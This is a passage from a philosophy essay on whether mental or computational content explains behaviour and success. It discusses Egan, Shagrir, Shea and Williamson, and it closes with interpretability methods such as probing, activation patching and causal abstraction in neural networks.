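Egan's view of the gloss seems to have become more modest. In 1999 she wrote that attributing content "plays a crucial explanatory role", and that we can explain how the visual system detects depth only by treating its states as representations. In her *Brains Blog* precis of her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, she holds that facts about the normal environment are enough to explain the system's success without treating it as representational. The later view fits her example better, because once we know that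 the filter's outputs correlate with boundaries, saying that they represent boundaries doesn't further explain why the filter works.

Christopher Peacocke objects that psychologists often try to explain why someone is in a state with content, such as seeing that a cup is near. If computation involves only non-semantic states, it seems able to explain only other non-semantic states. Egan replies that an explanation of a fact about content need not mention content. This seems right, since chemists can explain why water is wet without supposing that each molecule is wet.

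A commenter on the summary raised a related worry, that nobody can tell which correlations matter without first deciding what the system is doing. A frog's internal state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Egan agrees that the choice between these depends partly on whether the theorist is interested in the frog's ecology, its survival or its prey-catching mechanism. But this means choices of convenience affect the theory proper as well as the gloss. The more important difference is that the frog's state would still correlate with flies if nobody described it as representing anything.

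### Face cells and what the brain can decode

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to show that content belongs in the theory proper by Egan's own standards. Heemskerk takes two requirements for this from Egan's work. First, scientists must classify internal states partly by their content, so that changing a state's content would mean changing the system itself. Second, the content must be determined by a natural relation between the state and the world, not by what is convenient for readers.

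The main evidence is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who recorded from single face-responsive cells in macaques' brains. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 pictures of faces and used a statistical method to find the 25 features that accounted for most of the variation in shape. The first feature combined hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 features described appearance, such as skin texture and hue, so 50 numbers described each face.

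Chang and Tsao found that each cell roughly computes a *dot product*. It multiplies each of the face's 50 numbers by the cell's weight for that feature and adds up the results. Suppose, to simplify, that a face has only two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance. A cell with weights of 1 and 0 gives 3, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 gives 2. Real cells respond to about six features on average. Some respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, and the two kinds are most common in different areas. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face from the responses of about 200 cells.

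Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so only content distinguishes them. But a dot product with weights of 1 and 0 is a different function from one with weights of 0 and 1, much as adding two is a different function from adding three. Heemskerk considers this objection and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which researchers discover from how the cells respond to features of faces. That is true, but no mathematical principle determined the sorter's threshold of 0.6 either. A number can describe a system's internal workings even if its value came from the outside world or researchers need real faces to measure it.

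Heemskerk's other evidence is about *decoding*, the recovery of information from neural activity. Lee de-Wit and colleagues complained in 2016 that neuroscientists often ask what an experimenter can read from the brain instead of what the rest of the brain can. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that only some of the information they could decode was statistically related to behaviour. Heemskerk concludes that a state's content should include only what later stages of processing can recover. If so, any change in content should affect how, or how well, the system performs its task.

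The proposal rules out some contents that would otherwise be a problem. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons it feeds respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter could tell green from blue by watching the first neuron, but the difference in its firing would not affect the rest of the brain.

Heemskerk tests the claim that a change in content changes the system by imagining that all faces become flat, like those of mannequins, but each gives off its own sound. Cells that used to carry information about shape now carry information about sound. If the animal stops recognising faces, the system has obviously changed. If it still recognises them, Heemskerk argues that it must be using a different strategy, because sounds now define the cells' weights.

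The second possibility doesn't require any change in what the cells compute. If the sounds produced exactly the same pattern of input to the cells as the shapes had, the cells could go on multiplying by the same weights, and the animal's neurons would fire as before. Scientists would still have to revise their account of where the input came from. Heemskerk's test for a change to the system itself is too easy to pass, because it counts any change that forces scientists to revise their hypothesis about how the system performs the task.

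Decoding helps even less with twins, because what later stages can recover depends on their wiring, and twins have the same wiring. The sorters' wiring can rule out that H carries a peach's exact weight, but it gives no reason to read H as "bruised" rather than "mouldy".

Heemskerk argues more convincingly that scientists need a precise account of what the cells respond to. The study's technical notion of shape is far more informative than the word "face", which Heemskerk agrees is only a gloss here. Heemskerk also restricts the argument to abilities directed at things outside the system, and cites Nicholas Shea's view that explaining these requires mentioning the outside world. Egan could accept most of this by adding the more precise correlations to the environmental part of her theory. As Heemskerk notes, Chang and Tsao's suggestion that the brain itself decodes faces in this way needs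 further testing.

### One gate, two logical functions

A different objection is that the mathematics may depend on content. Fresco (2021), in *Long‑arm functional individuation of computation*, describes an electrical gate that outputs 4–6 volts only when both of its inputs are at 4–6 volts, and otherwise outputs 1–3 volts. To find out which logical function the gate computes, someone has to decide which voltage stands for 1, or "true":

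| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 V | 1–3 V | 1–3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 1–3 V | 4–6 V | 1–3 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4–6 V | 1–3 V | 1–3 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the fifth is OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The gate's physical behaviour doesn't determine which function it computes. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*.

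Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, puts such a gate in control of a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. In one arrangement, a touched sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. With the gate in the table, the arm then moves only when something touches both sides, and AND seems to explain why. In another arrangement, a touched sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. It now moves when something touches either side, and OR seems to explain why. (Shagrir's own gate is the mirror image of this one, so its first arrangement gives OR and its second gives AND.)

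The gate is the same in both arrangements, so something outside it must make AND the right description in one and OR in the other. Shagrir argues that the voltages represent pressure on the left or the right, and that these contents determine which function the gate computes. This would be awkward for Egan, who treats cognitive content as only a gloss. If that content determines what a system computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too. She could avoid this by leaving AND and OR out of the theory, but then mathematical content would also be a gloss.

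In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the outside facts are causal, not semantic. How the gate responds to a given voltage depends on its internal organisation. She thinks that once we have specified its behaviour for every input, content has nothing left to determine.

Egan describes the gate as receiving high voltages in one arrangement and low voltages in the other. This isn't quite right, because an untouched sensor also sends a voltage, so the gate receives both kinds in each arrangement. The arrangements differ in which voltage a touched sensor sends and which output moves the arm. But these are facts about wiring that an electrician could discover without knowing what any voltage represents, so Egan's main point still holds.

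However, Egan's reply makes the choice between AND and OR less important than her theory suggests. The table of voltages and the wiring diagram already explain when the arm moves, and either logical description can be translated into the other by exchanging 1 and 0, so the choice is rather like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Egan comes close to accepting this in the summary of her book, where she says that even mathematical content has a practical rationale and serves to describe a mechanism's causal organisation. If so, the explanation comes from the causal organisation, and the mathematics is a good way of describing it.

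### Choosing between computations without content

A gate with three voltage ranges is harder to deal with. In a version that Fresco takes from Shagrir, the ranges are low (1–2 V), medium (2–3 V) and high (4–6 V). The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium and high both count as 1. The two assignments group the voltages differently, so exchanging 1 and 0 doesn't turn one into the other.

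Connecting this gate to an arm need not settle whether it computes AND or OR. Suppose a low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a medium output by between 45 and 90, and a high output by more than 90. The answer then depends on whether a medium movement counts as a movement. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that we can find out what a nervous system computes by looking no further than its sense organs and muscles, but Shagrir argues that we sometimes have to look further.

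But we can look further without appealing to content. If the arm's job is to press a switch that it reaches at 100 degrees, only a high output is useful, and AND is the helpful description. If the switch is at 60 degrees, a medium output also works, and OR is better. The position of the switch and the arm's job determine which description is better, whatever the voltages represent.

*The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (2019), by Harbecke and Shagrir, describes a case where meaning seems more important. An aircraft marshaller hears beeps through earphones and raises one arm for a beep on one side and both arms for beeps on both sides. The marshaller computes AND if only raising both arms counts as 1, and OR if raising at least one arm does. Raising both arms is an internationally agreed signal for where a pilot should stop the aircraft, which is a good reason to choose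 AND. But the agreement affects what happens on the runway because pilots respond to two raised arms and not to one, and an observer could discover this without knowing what the signal meant.

Fresco develops a general view of this kind, in which a system's biological function can determine what it computes, and that function may involve things well outside the body. Fresco imagines a rodent brain circuit that receives one signal for hunger and another for the sight of something edible. A hopping mouse looks for food only when it gets both signals, so the circuit computes AND. A golden hamster, which hoards food even when it isn't hungry, looks for food when it gets either signal, so its circuit computes OR.

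This example supports the view less well than the arm does. If the hamster's circuit makes it look for food after one signal and the mouse's doesn't, the two circuits respond differently to their inputs, and we could tell them apart without knowing anything about seeds or hoarding. Fresco needs a case like the one with the switch, in which the circuits respond identically but have different uses.

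*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025), by Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf, also relies on functions that involve distant things, but argues that this need not bring in semantic content. A supporter of Dretske might object that, for a state, having content just is having the right function. If so, content and function don't compete to determine the computation, and the disagreement is largely about whether to call the same facts semantic.

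Other philosophers try to avoid the choice. Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by its physical structure alone, so he doesn't have to decide whether a gate computes AND or OR. The drawback is that a water-powered gate with the same pattern of inputs and outputs as an electrical one would count as performing a different computation. Dimitri Coelho Mollo counts the two gates as equivalent because they respond in the same way to two classes of input, and he treats assigning the logical labels as a further step. This seems to fit computer science better, although Fresco doubts that it fits explanations in which scientists name the mathematical function itself.

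Harbecke and Shagrir, unlike Rescorla, accept that computation is insensitive to content, but rely on indeterminacy to defend content's causal relevance. One way to fill in their reasoning is to distinguish what happens during a computation from what makes it the computation it is. The gate responds only to voltages, but content might still make it an AND gate. If the gate's computing AND is the reason the arm moves only when something touches both sides, then content seems relevant to the movement.

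However, something can determine how we should describe an event without affecting what the event causes. In tennis, the score determines whether a serve wins the match, but it doesn't change where the ball lands once the player has hit it. The score does affect what happens next, because the players know it and shake hands. The arm, by contrast, responds only to the output voltage, regardless of which function the gate computes.

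Content might therefore help to determine what a system computes without influencing how it moves, and the same would be true of function or use. Richmond, in *Computational Externalism*, argues from research on colour vision that the brain has its computational structure only in relation to its environment. If this is right, twins with identical brains could perform different computations, and the argument from twins would apply to computation as it does to broad content. Egan could no longer assume that twins must share a computation, though she could still explain their matching movements by their shared physical organisation.

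## Explaining success rather than movement

H opens the sorter's gate regardless of what it means. A defender of broad content can accept this and ask instead why the machine usually sorts correctly, which facts about its insides alone probably can't explain.

### What makes the sorter accurate

If 100 bruised peaches and 100 sound ones pass the sensor, the machine rejects 90 of the bruised ones and keeps 90 of the sound ones, so it treats 90% of them correctly. The equal numbers matter because if only 100 peaches in 1,000 were bruised, a machine with its gate jammed shut would also be right 90% of the time, simply by keeping every peach.

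The machine succeeds partly because of its rule, which is to open the gate for high readings and not for low ones, and partly because bruised peaches in this orchard usually give high readings and sound ones usually don't. If half the peaches of each kind had given high readings, the machine would have treated only 100 of the 200 correctly, which is no better than chance, even though it would have responded to every reading in the same way.

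So an explanation of the machine's accuracy has to mention a relation between the machine and the peaches, but it doesn't obviously have to mention content. Egan, for instance, would include the correlation between H and bruising in her theory and treat "H means 'bruised'" as a gloss. To belong in the explanation, content would have to add something to the correlation, or at least summarize it usefully.

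### Matching and tracking

The Paris and cat examples show one way a cause that depends on the surroundings might be better proportioned to an effect than its rivals. Yablo describes two others, the first of which he calls matching. Suppose he wins a prize on a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. An explanation that instead listed the beliefs he used, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, and added that each was true would be too detailed, because he would still have won if the host had asked other questions about snacks. He would also have won if the facts about salty food had been different and his beliefs had differed to match.

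Baker's quiz show example suggests that success doesn't strictly require correct beliefs. The judges respond to the sounds a contestant makes, so someone whose false beliefs happened to lead them to say the right words would also win. Still, correct beliefs are the normal way to give correct answers, and apart from cheating, it is hard to think of another way that would work for almost any set of questions.

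Twins can be equally successful in this way. Oscar's beliefs about water and his counterpart's beliefs about XYZ may be equally accurate, and each man might win a quiz on his own planet. The same relation to their surroundings explains both men's success. The difference in content between their beliefs matters only because it affects which facts would make those beliefs true.

Yablo's third model is tracking. Someone sees a ball and catches it a moment later. Yablo thinks that their seeing the ball explains the catch better than the fact that they had an experience as of a ball at a certain place and the ball was there. The exact place didn't matter much, because they would have adjusted if the ball had been elsewhere. A person who sees a ball is also in a good position to keep having accurate experiences of it as it moves. A hallucination that happened to put the ball in the right place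 for an instant would be much less useful.

This seems right about the catch, but it doesn't challenge the locality premise. At each moment, the state of the catcher's brain and the light reaching their eyes are enough to produce the next movement of the hand. If we know that the catcher sees the ball, we also know that later inputs will keep correcting the hand's course.

### Shea's theory of content

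Nicholas Shea built a theory of content around explanations of success in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). It has roughly these parts:

1. The system produces some outcome robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
2. Some process has stabilised this outcome, so that the system produces it partly because of its past consequences. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback.
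3. The system's internal states stand in relations to the world that it can exploit, such as correlations.
4. The content of a state comes from the relation that most directly explains how the system achieved the stabilised outcome.

The peach sorter removes bruised fruit, an outcome the workers stabilised by tuning the machine. H may correlate with several things besides bruising, including growth on the windy side of the tree, but that correlation helped only because wind knocks the peaches about and bruises them. The correlation with bruising explains the machine's success more directly, so H means "bruised".

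Like Dretske, Shea makes content depend on history. But he uses content mainly to explain how a system succeeds, whereas Dretske used it to explain why the system is wired as it is. Shea also expects false representations to explain failures. For example, the sorter throws away a sound peach because it has represented the peach as bruised.

Even if content is by definition whatever explains success, we still have to discover what content a particular state has. The definition makes it trivial that content explains success, but someone had to find out that H's connection with bruising, and not its connection with wind, made the sorter useful.

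A more serious difficulty is that the machine's present success depends on present conditions rather than on the past success that determines its content. If the growers move the plum sorter to the peach orchard, it will treat 90% of an equal mixture of peaches correctly from the first day. But its state H will still mean "mouldy", so H will be false when a bruised peach with no mould comes past. The machine will misrepresent most of the fruit it rejects, even though it does what the growers want.

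Shea could fairly reply that rejecting bruised peaches isn't yet the plum sorter's task, and that his theory is about how systems perform their own tasks. If the growers keep the machine because it works well on peaches, H may eventually come to mean "bruised". But the reply also implies that content is a good guide to success only where the relations that fixed it still hold, so a grower who wants to predict how the machine will do on a batch of peaches needs to know about that batch.

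### Prime conditions

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Timothy Williamson (2002) makes a more ambitious claim about broad states. He argues that knowing something can explain what a person does better than any internal part of that knowledge can, and that adding a separate fact about the environment does not always make the internal explanation as good.

A condition is *narrow* if whether a person meets it depends only on their internal state, and *environmental* if it depends only on their surroundings. A *composite* condition is the conjunction of a narrow condition and an environmental one, and a *prime* condition is one that isn't composite.

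We can show that a condition is prime by finding two cases where it holds and a third where it doesn't, even though the third is internally like the first and externally like the second. If the condition were composite, it would hold in the third case too, because that case would meet the narrow half as the first does and the environmental half as the second does. Williamson compares this with colour and shape. If a black sphere and a white cube both have some property and a black cube lacks it, the property can't be the conjunction of a colour and a shape.

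One of his examples is seeing water. In each case below, light from water reaches only one eye, and a device sends the other eye light that looks just the same. A head injury stops the brain from processing the signals from one eye.

| Case | Eye that gets light from water | Eye whose signals the brain processes | Sees water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Yes |
| B | Left | Left | Yes |
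| C | Left | Right | No |

Case C is internally like A and externally like B, so seeing water is prime.

Correct treatment of a peach is prime by the same test, because the sorter achieves it in H with a bruised peach and in L with a sound one, but not in H with a sound one. We can still describe this condition completely as "in H with a bruised peach, or in L with a sound one". This description is a disjunction rather than a single conjunction, but it mentions only the state of the machine and the state of the peach. *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004), a set of lecture notes, ends with the question of whether an internalist could similarly hold that different instances of a broad state break down in different ways. The sorter example suggests that an internalist could.

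Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, make a related objection about belief. On a view like Fodor's, to believe that tigers growl is to have a representation that both plays the role of a belief and means that tigers growl. The internal and external parts concern the same representation, so combining the internal part of one case with the external part of another need not produce a belief. The view therefore divides belief into internal and external factors without implying that belief is composite in Williamson's sense.

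In *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, Ruben finds a similar problem with learning from testimony. A listener who trusts Smith when only Brown is trustworthy learns nothing by testimony, even though the listener trusts someone and someone is trustworthy. Ruben thinks the test conflates a general condition, trusting a trustworthy person, with specific conditions about Smith and Brown.

These objections show that the formal result is compatible with many ordinary accounts of belief and knowledge. They don't refute it, because a condition that links an internal fact to an external one is not a conjunction of the two. Magnus and Cohen report that Williamson accepts that his proof doesn't apply to accounts whose factors are linked. He replies that the internal factor would still have to be good enough to explain what people do, and he gives examples meant to show that it isn't.

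### The burglar who stayed all night

A man digs up treasure because he knew it was under the tree. Williamson points out that if we say only that he believed it was there, we have not explained why he found it. We can explain this by adding that his belief was true, but Williamson thinks that even true belief is sometimes a worse explanation than knowledge.

A burglar ransacks a house all night, at the risk of getting caught. Williamson suggests that the burglar did this because, on entering, the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. Suppose the burglar had merely had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house, based on a tip that it was under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. On finding nothing under the bed, the burglar would probably have given up and left.

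Suppose 100 burglars each enter a house with a true belief that it contains a diamond. Fifty of them know that it does, and 45 of these search all night. Of the other 50, only 20 do. The probability of searching all night is then 90% given knowledge but 65% given true belief, since the true believers include both groups. According to Williamson, this lower probability makes true belief a worse explanation of the search than knowledge, unless something compensates for it.

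Williamson's example requires a burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house but not where it is. A burglar who knew exactly where it was would take it and leave. This requirement is presumably part of what Williamson means by suitable background conditions.

Magnus and Cohen reply that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains the behaviour just as well as knowledge does. In another of Williamson's examples, a visitor knocks on your door and you don't answer. Williamson thinks the visitor is more likely to take offence if they know that you are in than if they only have a true belief that you are, because someone who knows is less likely to change their mind when nobody comes. Magnus and Cohen answer that a visitor whose belief will survive the silence will be just as offended, whether or not it counts as knowledge. They add that knowledge isn't perfectly durable either,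 since a visitor could know that you are in and then forget.

In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins defends Williamson with a dilemma. If "will survive scrutiny" means that the belief is held stubbornly, it doesn't fit every case, because many people who know things are not stubborn about them. If it means that the belief is safely and dependably true, it may just mean that the belief is knowledge. But Magnus and Cohen don't have to accept either reading. They say that a theory of how beliefs persist could state the relevant factors in full, and that some of these would have little to do with whether the belief is knowledge.

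Durable belief, the proposed substitute for knowledge, is not an internal state, because whether the burglar's belief will last depends on what the burglar will find. Suppose two burglars who are alike inside enter two houses, and one house contains a convincing letter saying that the diamond has gone to the bank. Only the burglar in the other house will still have his belief in the morning. Replacing knowledge with durable belief therefore doesn't make the explanation purely internal, though it may help a philosopher who prefers belief to knowledge.

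Suppose two burglars, again in the same internal states, have each heard from a friend that there is a diamond in the house. One friend has seen it, and the other made a lucky guess. If the two houses have the same contents in the same places, the burglars will meet the same evidence, open the same drawers and leave at the same time. Knowledge has no influence on their movements beyond that of their internal states and inputs. Attributing knowledge is still useful because nobody can tell at the start of the night what those states and inputs will be, and a person who knows something is less likely to meet evidence that changes their mind.

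Logins emphasizes this resilience. Burglars who know about the diamond are more likely to go on believing in it after finding the safe empty than burglars who are right by luck. Logins also cites experiments by John Turri, in which people's predictions of what someone would do correlated more closely with whether they thought the person knew something than with whether they thought the person believed it. These experiments are good evidence about how people predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that knowledge causes it. It would make sense for people to rely on something resilient when making predictions.

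Molyneux (2007), in *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, argues that broad states are causally inert. In one case, as Logins describes it, someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that there is a diamond in the house, but still ransacks it all night. In another, a newly formed physical duplicate takes the burglar's place and does the same. Logins answers that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining all of them. This is correct, since poison likewise explains some deaths but not all, but the cases still seem to show that searching doesn't require knowledge. They don't raise the same problem for explanations of success, because in the first case the burglar doesn't get the diamond.

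Jens Kipper suggested in 2018 that the best explanation of the burglar's search cites a belief that lasts all night. Such a belief correlates with the search more closely than either the burglar's knowledge at the door or their continuing knowledge does, because knowledge is easier to lose than belief. Logins objects that two things can happen together without one causing the other, as when someone digests their lunch throughout an afternoon walk. This comparison seems unfair to Kipper, because the burglar's belief at two o'clock comes before the searching at three and very plausibly causes it.

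A better objection, from Logins, is that Kipper's reasoning would make initial beliefs as dispensable as initial knowledge, because a state that lasts through the action will always correlate with the action more closely than an initial state does. Kipper also concedes that knowledge explains more than belief does if we consider only facts from before the search. Both explanations can be right, because the belief keeps the burglar searching from one hour to the next and the knowledge makes it likely that the belief will last.

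Steglich-Petersen (2010), in *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*, accepts that knowledge is sometimes essential to the power of a causal explanation, but denies that this makes knowledge itself a causal factor. This seems right about the burglar case.

### Succeeding on purpose

A different defence of knowledge starts from intentional action. Pavese (2021) says in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility* that believing there is water in the fridge can explain why someone tries to get a bottle, whether or not there is one. Pavese thinks that psychologists should also explain why people succeed intentionally, and that belief isn't enough for that.

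In one example, Mary wants to kill her uncle with a bomb and presses the button on its remote control. A satellite designed to prevent bombings intercepts her signal and sends her uncle a warning. By bad luck, the frequency of the warning sets off the bomb. Mary tried to kill her uncle and succeeded, and she had a justified, true belief that pressing the button would do it. But Pavese thinks she didn't kill him intentionally, because she didn't know her plan would work. If this is right, an intentional action is more than an attempt plus the outside conditions that make it succeed.

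An example from Donald Davidson seems to count against this. A man presses hard as he signs the top sheet of a stack of carbon paper, hoping to sign every copy but not believing that he will. If all the copies come out legible, he seems to have made them intentionally without knowing that he would. Pavese replies that the man knew that success was likely enough, and that such knowledge can also guide action.

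Mary's case shows that trying to do something and succeeding is not enough for succeeding intentionally, since it also matters how the attempt led to the success. It is less clear that her lack of knowledge explains anything about the explosion. With the satellite in place, the bomb would still have gone off if she had understood everything about satellites and pressed the button anyway. Her original plan was flawed because it worked by a fluke, and would have failed on another frequency. Knowledge usually accompanies plans that would still work if things were slightly different, as seeing a ball accompanies being able to catch it wherever it goes.

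### An internal state plus a fact about the world

The simplest alternative to these broad states is to explain success by an internal state and a separate fact about the environment. Jackson (2009), in *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation*, argues that knowing and remembering are composite, a kind of conjunction of the internal and the external, but still have distinctive roles in causal explanations of behaviour. People in a deep coma know nothing, because the internal part is missing, and nobody knows that all swans are white, because some swans are black. These examples show that knowledge requires both parts, which Williamson can accept. He and Jackson disagree about whether the two parts are ever enough for knowledge.

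A single success can often be fully explained without broad content. Oscar got a drink because he took the clear liquid in front of him to be drinkable, and it was. The sorter threw out a bruised peach because it was in H and the peach was bruised. Both explanations would still work if Oscar were on Twin Earth or the machine had come from the plum orchard.

The composite also explains the sorter's 90% success rate. That figure follows from the threshold and the wiring, together with the proportions of bruised and sound peaches in the orchard that would give such a sensor a reading above 0.6. So it is an exaggeration to say that only a broad state can explain a record of success.

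The composite becomes less useful when we want to explain success in several places at once. Suppose that another orchard grows a darker variety of peach, which gives higher readings. Workers there settle on a threshold of 0.8, and their machine is also 90% accurate on equal numbers of bruised and sound fruit. With some more made-up numbers, the results might be:

| Threshold | Accuracy in the first orchard | Accuracy in the darker orchard |
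|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 90% |

A threshold of 0.6 leads to success in one orchard and failure in the other, so neither the threshold nor the colour of the peaches explains success on its own. In both successful cases, the machine's threshold suits its orchard. This is a prime condition, since it holds for 0.6 in the first orchard and for 0.8 in the darker one, but not for 0.6 in the darker one. Someone who insisted on composites could explain each success separately, including success in a third orchard, but they would have to start again each time and would miss why retuning a machine usually works. A moving ball can be in countless places, so the list of composites needed to explain success there would be endless.

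So explanations of success lose generality if they have to consist of an internal fact and an independent external one. But the relation that restores the generality need not be broad content. We can say that a threshold suits an orchard without saying what H means. "H is usually true" means much the same and also applies to machines without a threshold, but it can mislead when a machine is sold. A grower who buys a used plum sorter for peaches should test its readings against some bruised peaches, and can ignore what H meant to the previous owner.

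## Explaining neural networks by what their features represent

A grower who buys a used sorter can find out what it responds to by passing fruit under the sensor and watching the gate. Researchers can study a neural network in a similar way, and they can also read or change any number inside it. They often describe what they find in terms of content, saying, for example, that one pattern of activity represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents positive sentiment. But a neural network computes locally, like the sorters, so these explanations may face the same problem as explanations that cite beliefs about water.

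### Finding a feature and changing it

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by the weights of its connections, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary network called SmartCredit that calculates credit scores. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Lucie, a customer who wants to know why she scored 550, learns nothing useful from a diagram of the weights.

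Researchers therefore look for larger patterns, which they call *features*. A feature may be a single unit, but it is often a direction, a particular combination of activations across many units. Researchers can find a direction by training a *probe*, a small separate program that estimates some property of the input from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. They can also train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses each pattern of activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. They then label each item by looking at the inputs that make it most active.

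A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the network to a pond into which someone throws block letters. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that in poorly designed studies, probes seemed to extract more information from random encodings of words than from trained ones.

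To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change it. Millière and Buckner describe a common method called *activation patching*:

1. Researchers give a language model the words "The capital of France is" and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. They replace "France" with "Germany", and the model answers "Berlin".
3. They run the sentence about Germany again, but overwrite one part of the activations with the saved values from the sentence about France.

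If the model now answers "Paris", the overwritten part carries information that affects the answer. The intervention is real and very precise, but it changes only some numbers in a computer. If the researchers label that part "France", the label names a country, and the experiment did not change that country or whatever connects it with those numbers.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a component of the model (the vehicle) and for the property it represents (its content). Patching a component that represents France can show that the component affects the model's answer, but leaves open whether it does so because it represents France.

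Some labels don't raise this difficulty. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe "induction heads", components that help a model continue ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and attending to what followed it. This label describes what the component does with symbols, and it would be just as accurate whatever the symbols meant.

### Matching a network with a circuit

Labeling one component doesn't explain how the components work together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a standard for judging whether a network carries out a particular computation. It relies on *causal abstraction*, a mapping from a detailed causal model to a simpler one under which corresponding interventions on the two models have matching results.

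Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the shapes match and the faces match, and also if neither pair matches. A simple circuit can do this with inputs A1 and A2 for the shapes and A3 and A4 for the faces:

- B1 = 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, and 0 otherwise
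- B2 = 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 ("yes") if B1 and B2 are the same, and 0 otherwise

Call the network L and the circuit H. We need a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The matching condition is that, for every intervention *i* that ω covers:

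τ(Run(L, *i*)) = Run(H, ω(*i*))

Here Run(L, *i*) gives the values of all the network's variables after the intervention. The condition is that changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the change and then making it in the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network of thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units and an output. Two units in the first layer compute max(0, X1 − X2) and max(0, X2 − X1), which are both zero only if the inputs X1 and X2 match. Together these units correspond to B1. The other two units in that layer do the same for X3 and X4, and together correspond to B2.

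Let *a* be the sum of the first two units and *b* the sum of the other two. The rest of the network computes max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)), and an output of zero means "yes". If every input is 0 or 1, there are four possibilities:

| Shapes | Faces | *a* | *b* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
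| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Suppose the shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer is no. If we overwrite the first two units with the values they would have for mismatched shapes, *a* becomes 1 and the answer changes to yes. In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets B1 to 0. Since B2 is already 0, C becomes 1, which also means yes.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In 2024 Geiger and others studied a network that had learned the same task and found no groups of units that corresponded to B1 and B2. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations in a layer. For example, suppose the sum of two units' activations shows whether the shapes match, and their difference shows whether the faces match. Neither unit corresponds to B1 or B2, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for each.

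Matching results alone don't show which part of a network corresponds to which variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. Geiger and colleagues therefore also require that, after any rotation, each variable in the circuit have its own group of variables in the network. Even so, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that two models may allow more than one such mapping.

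### Harding's criteria and the contents of the inputs

To decide whether a component represents something, Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work by Harding:

1. *Information*: the vehicle carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the vehicle can misrepresent the property.

B2 meets all three. Its value depends on whether the faces match, and the circuit's answer depends on B2. If someone sets B2 to 0 when both faces are smiling, B2 is wrong, and so is the answer if B1 is correct.

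The third criterion is harder to apply to a trained network. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair of faces as a match but gets everything else right. The simple circuit then describes the network almost perfectly, and adding a special exception for that pair makes the description exact. But if we describe the network by the second circuit, it never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues recognise that we may have to prefer a less accurate circuit in order to say that the network misrepresents something, perhaps because that circuit is simpler or because a larger system treats the odd response as an error. This is the disjunction problem again, with "same, or this particular mismatched pair" in place of "bruised, or sound but with a high reading".

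Geiger and colleagues also assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and they leave open where those contents come from. B2 means that the faces show the same expression only because A3 and A4 are already about faces. Suppose we connect a copy of the hand-built network to a camera pointed at arrows, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The same mapping relates the copy to the circuit, and every intervention has the same result, but B2 is now about directions. The matching condition therefore cannot distinguish the twin networks. It can show that some vehicle in each network compares two inputs.

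### When the mapping does the work

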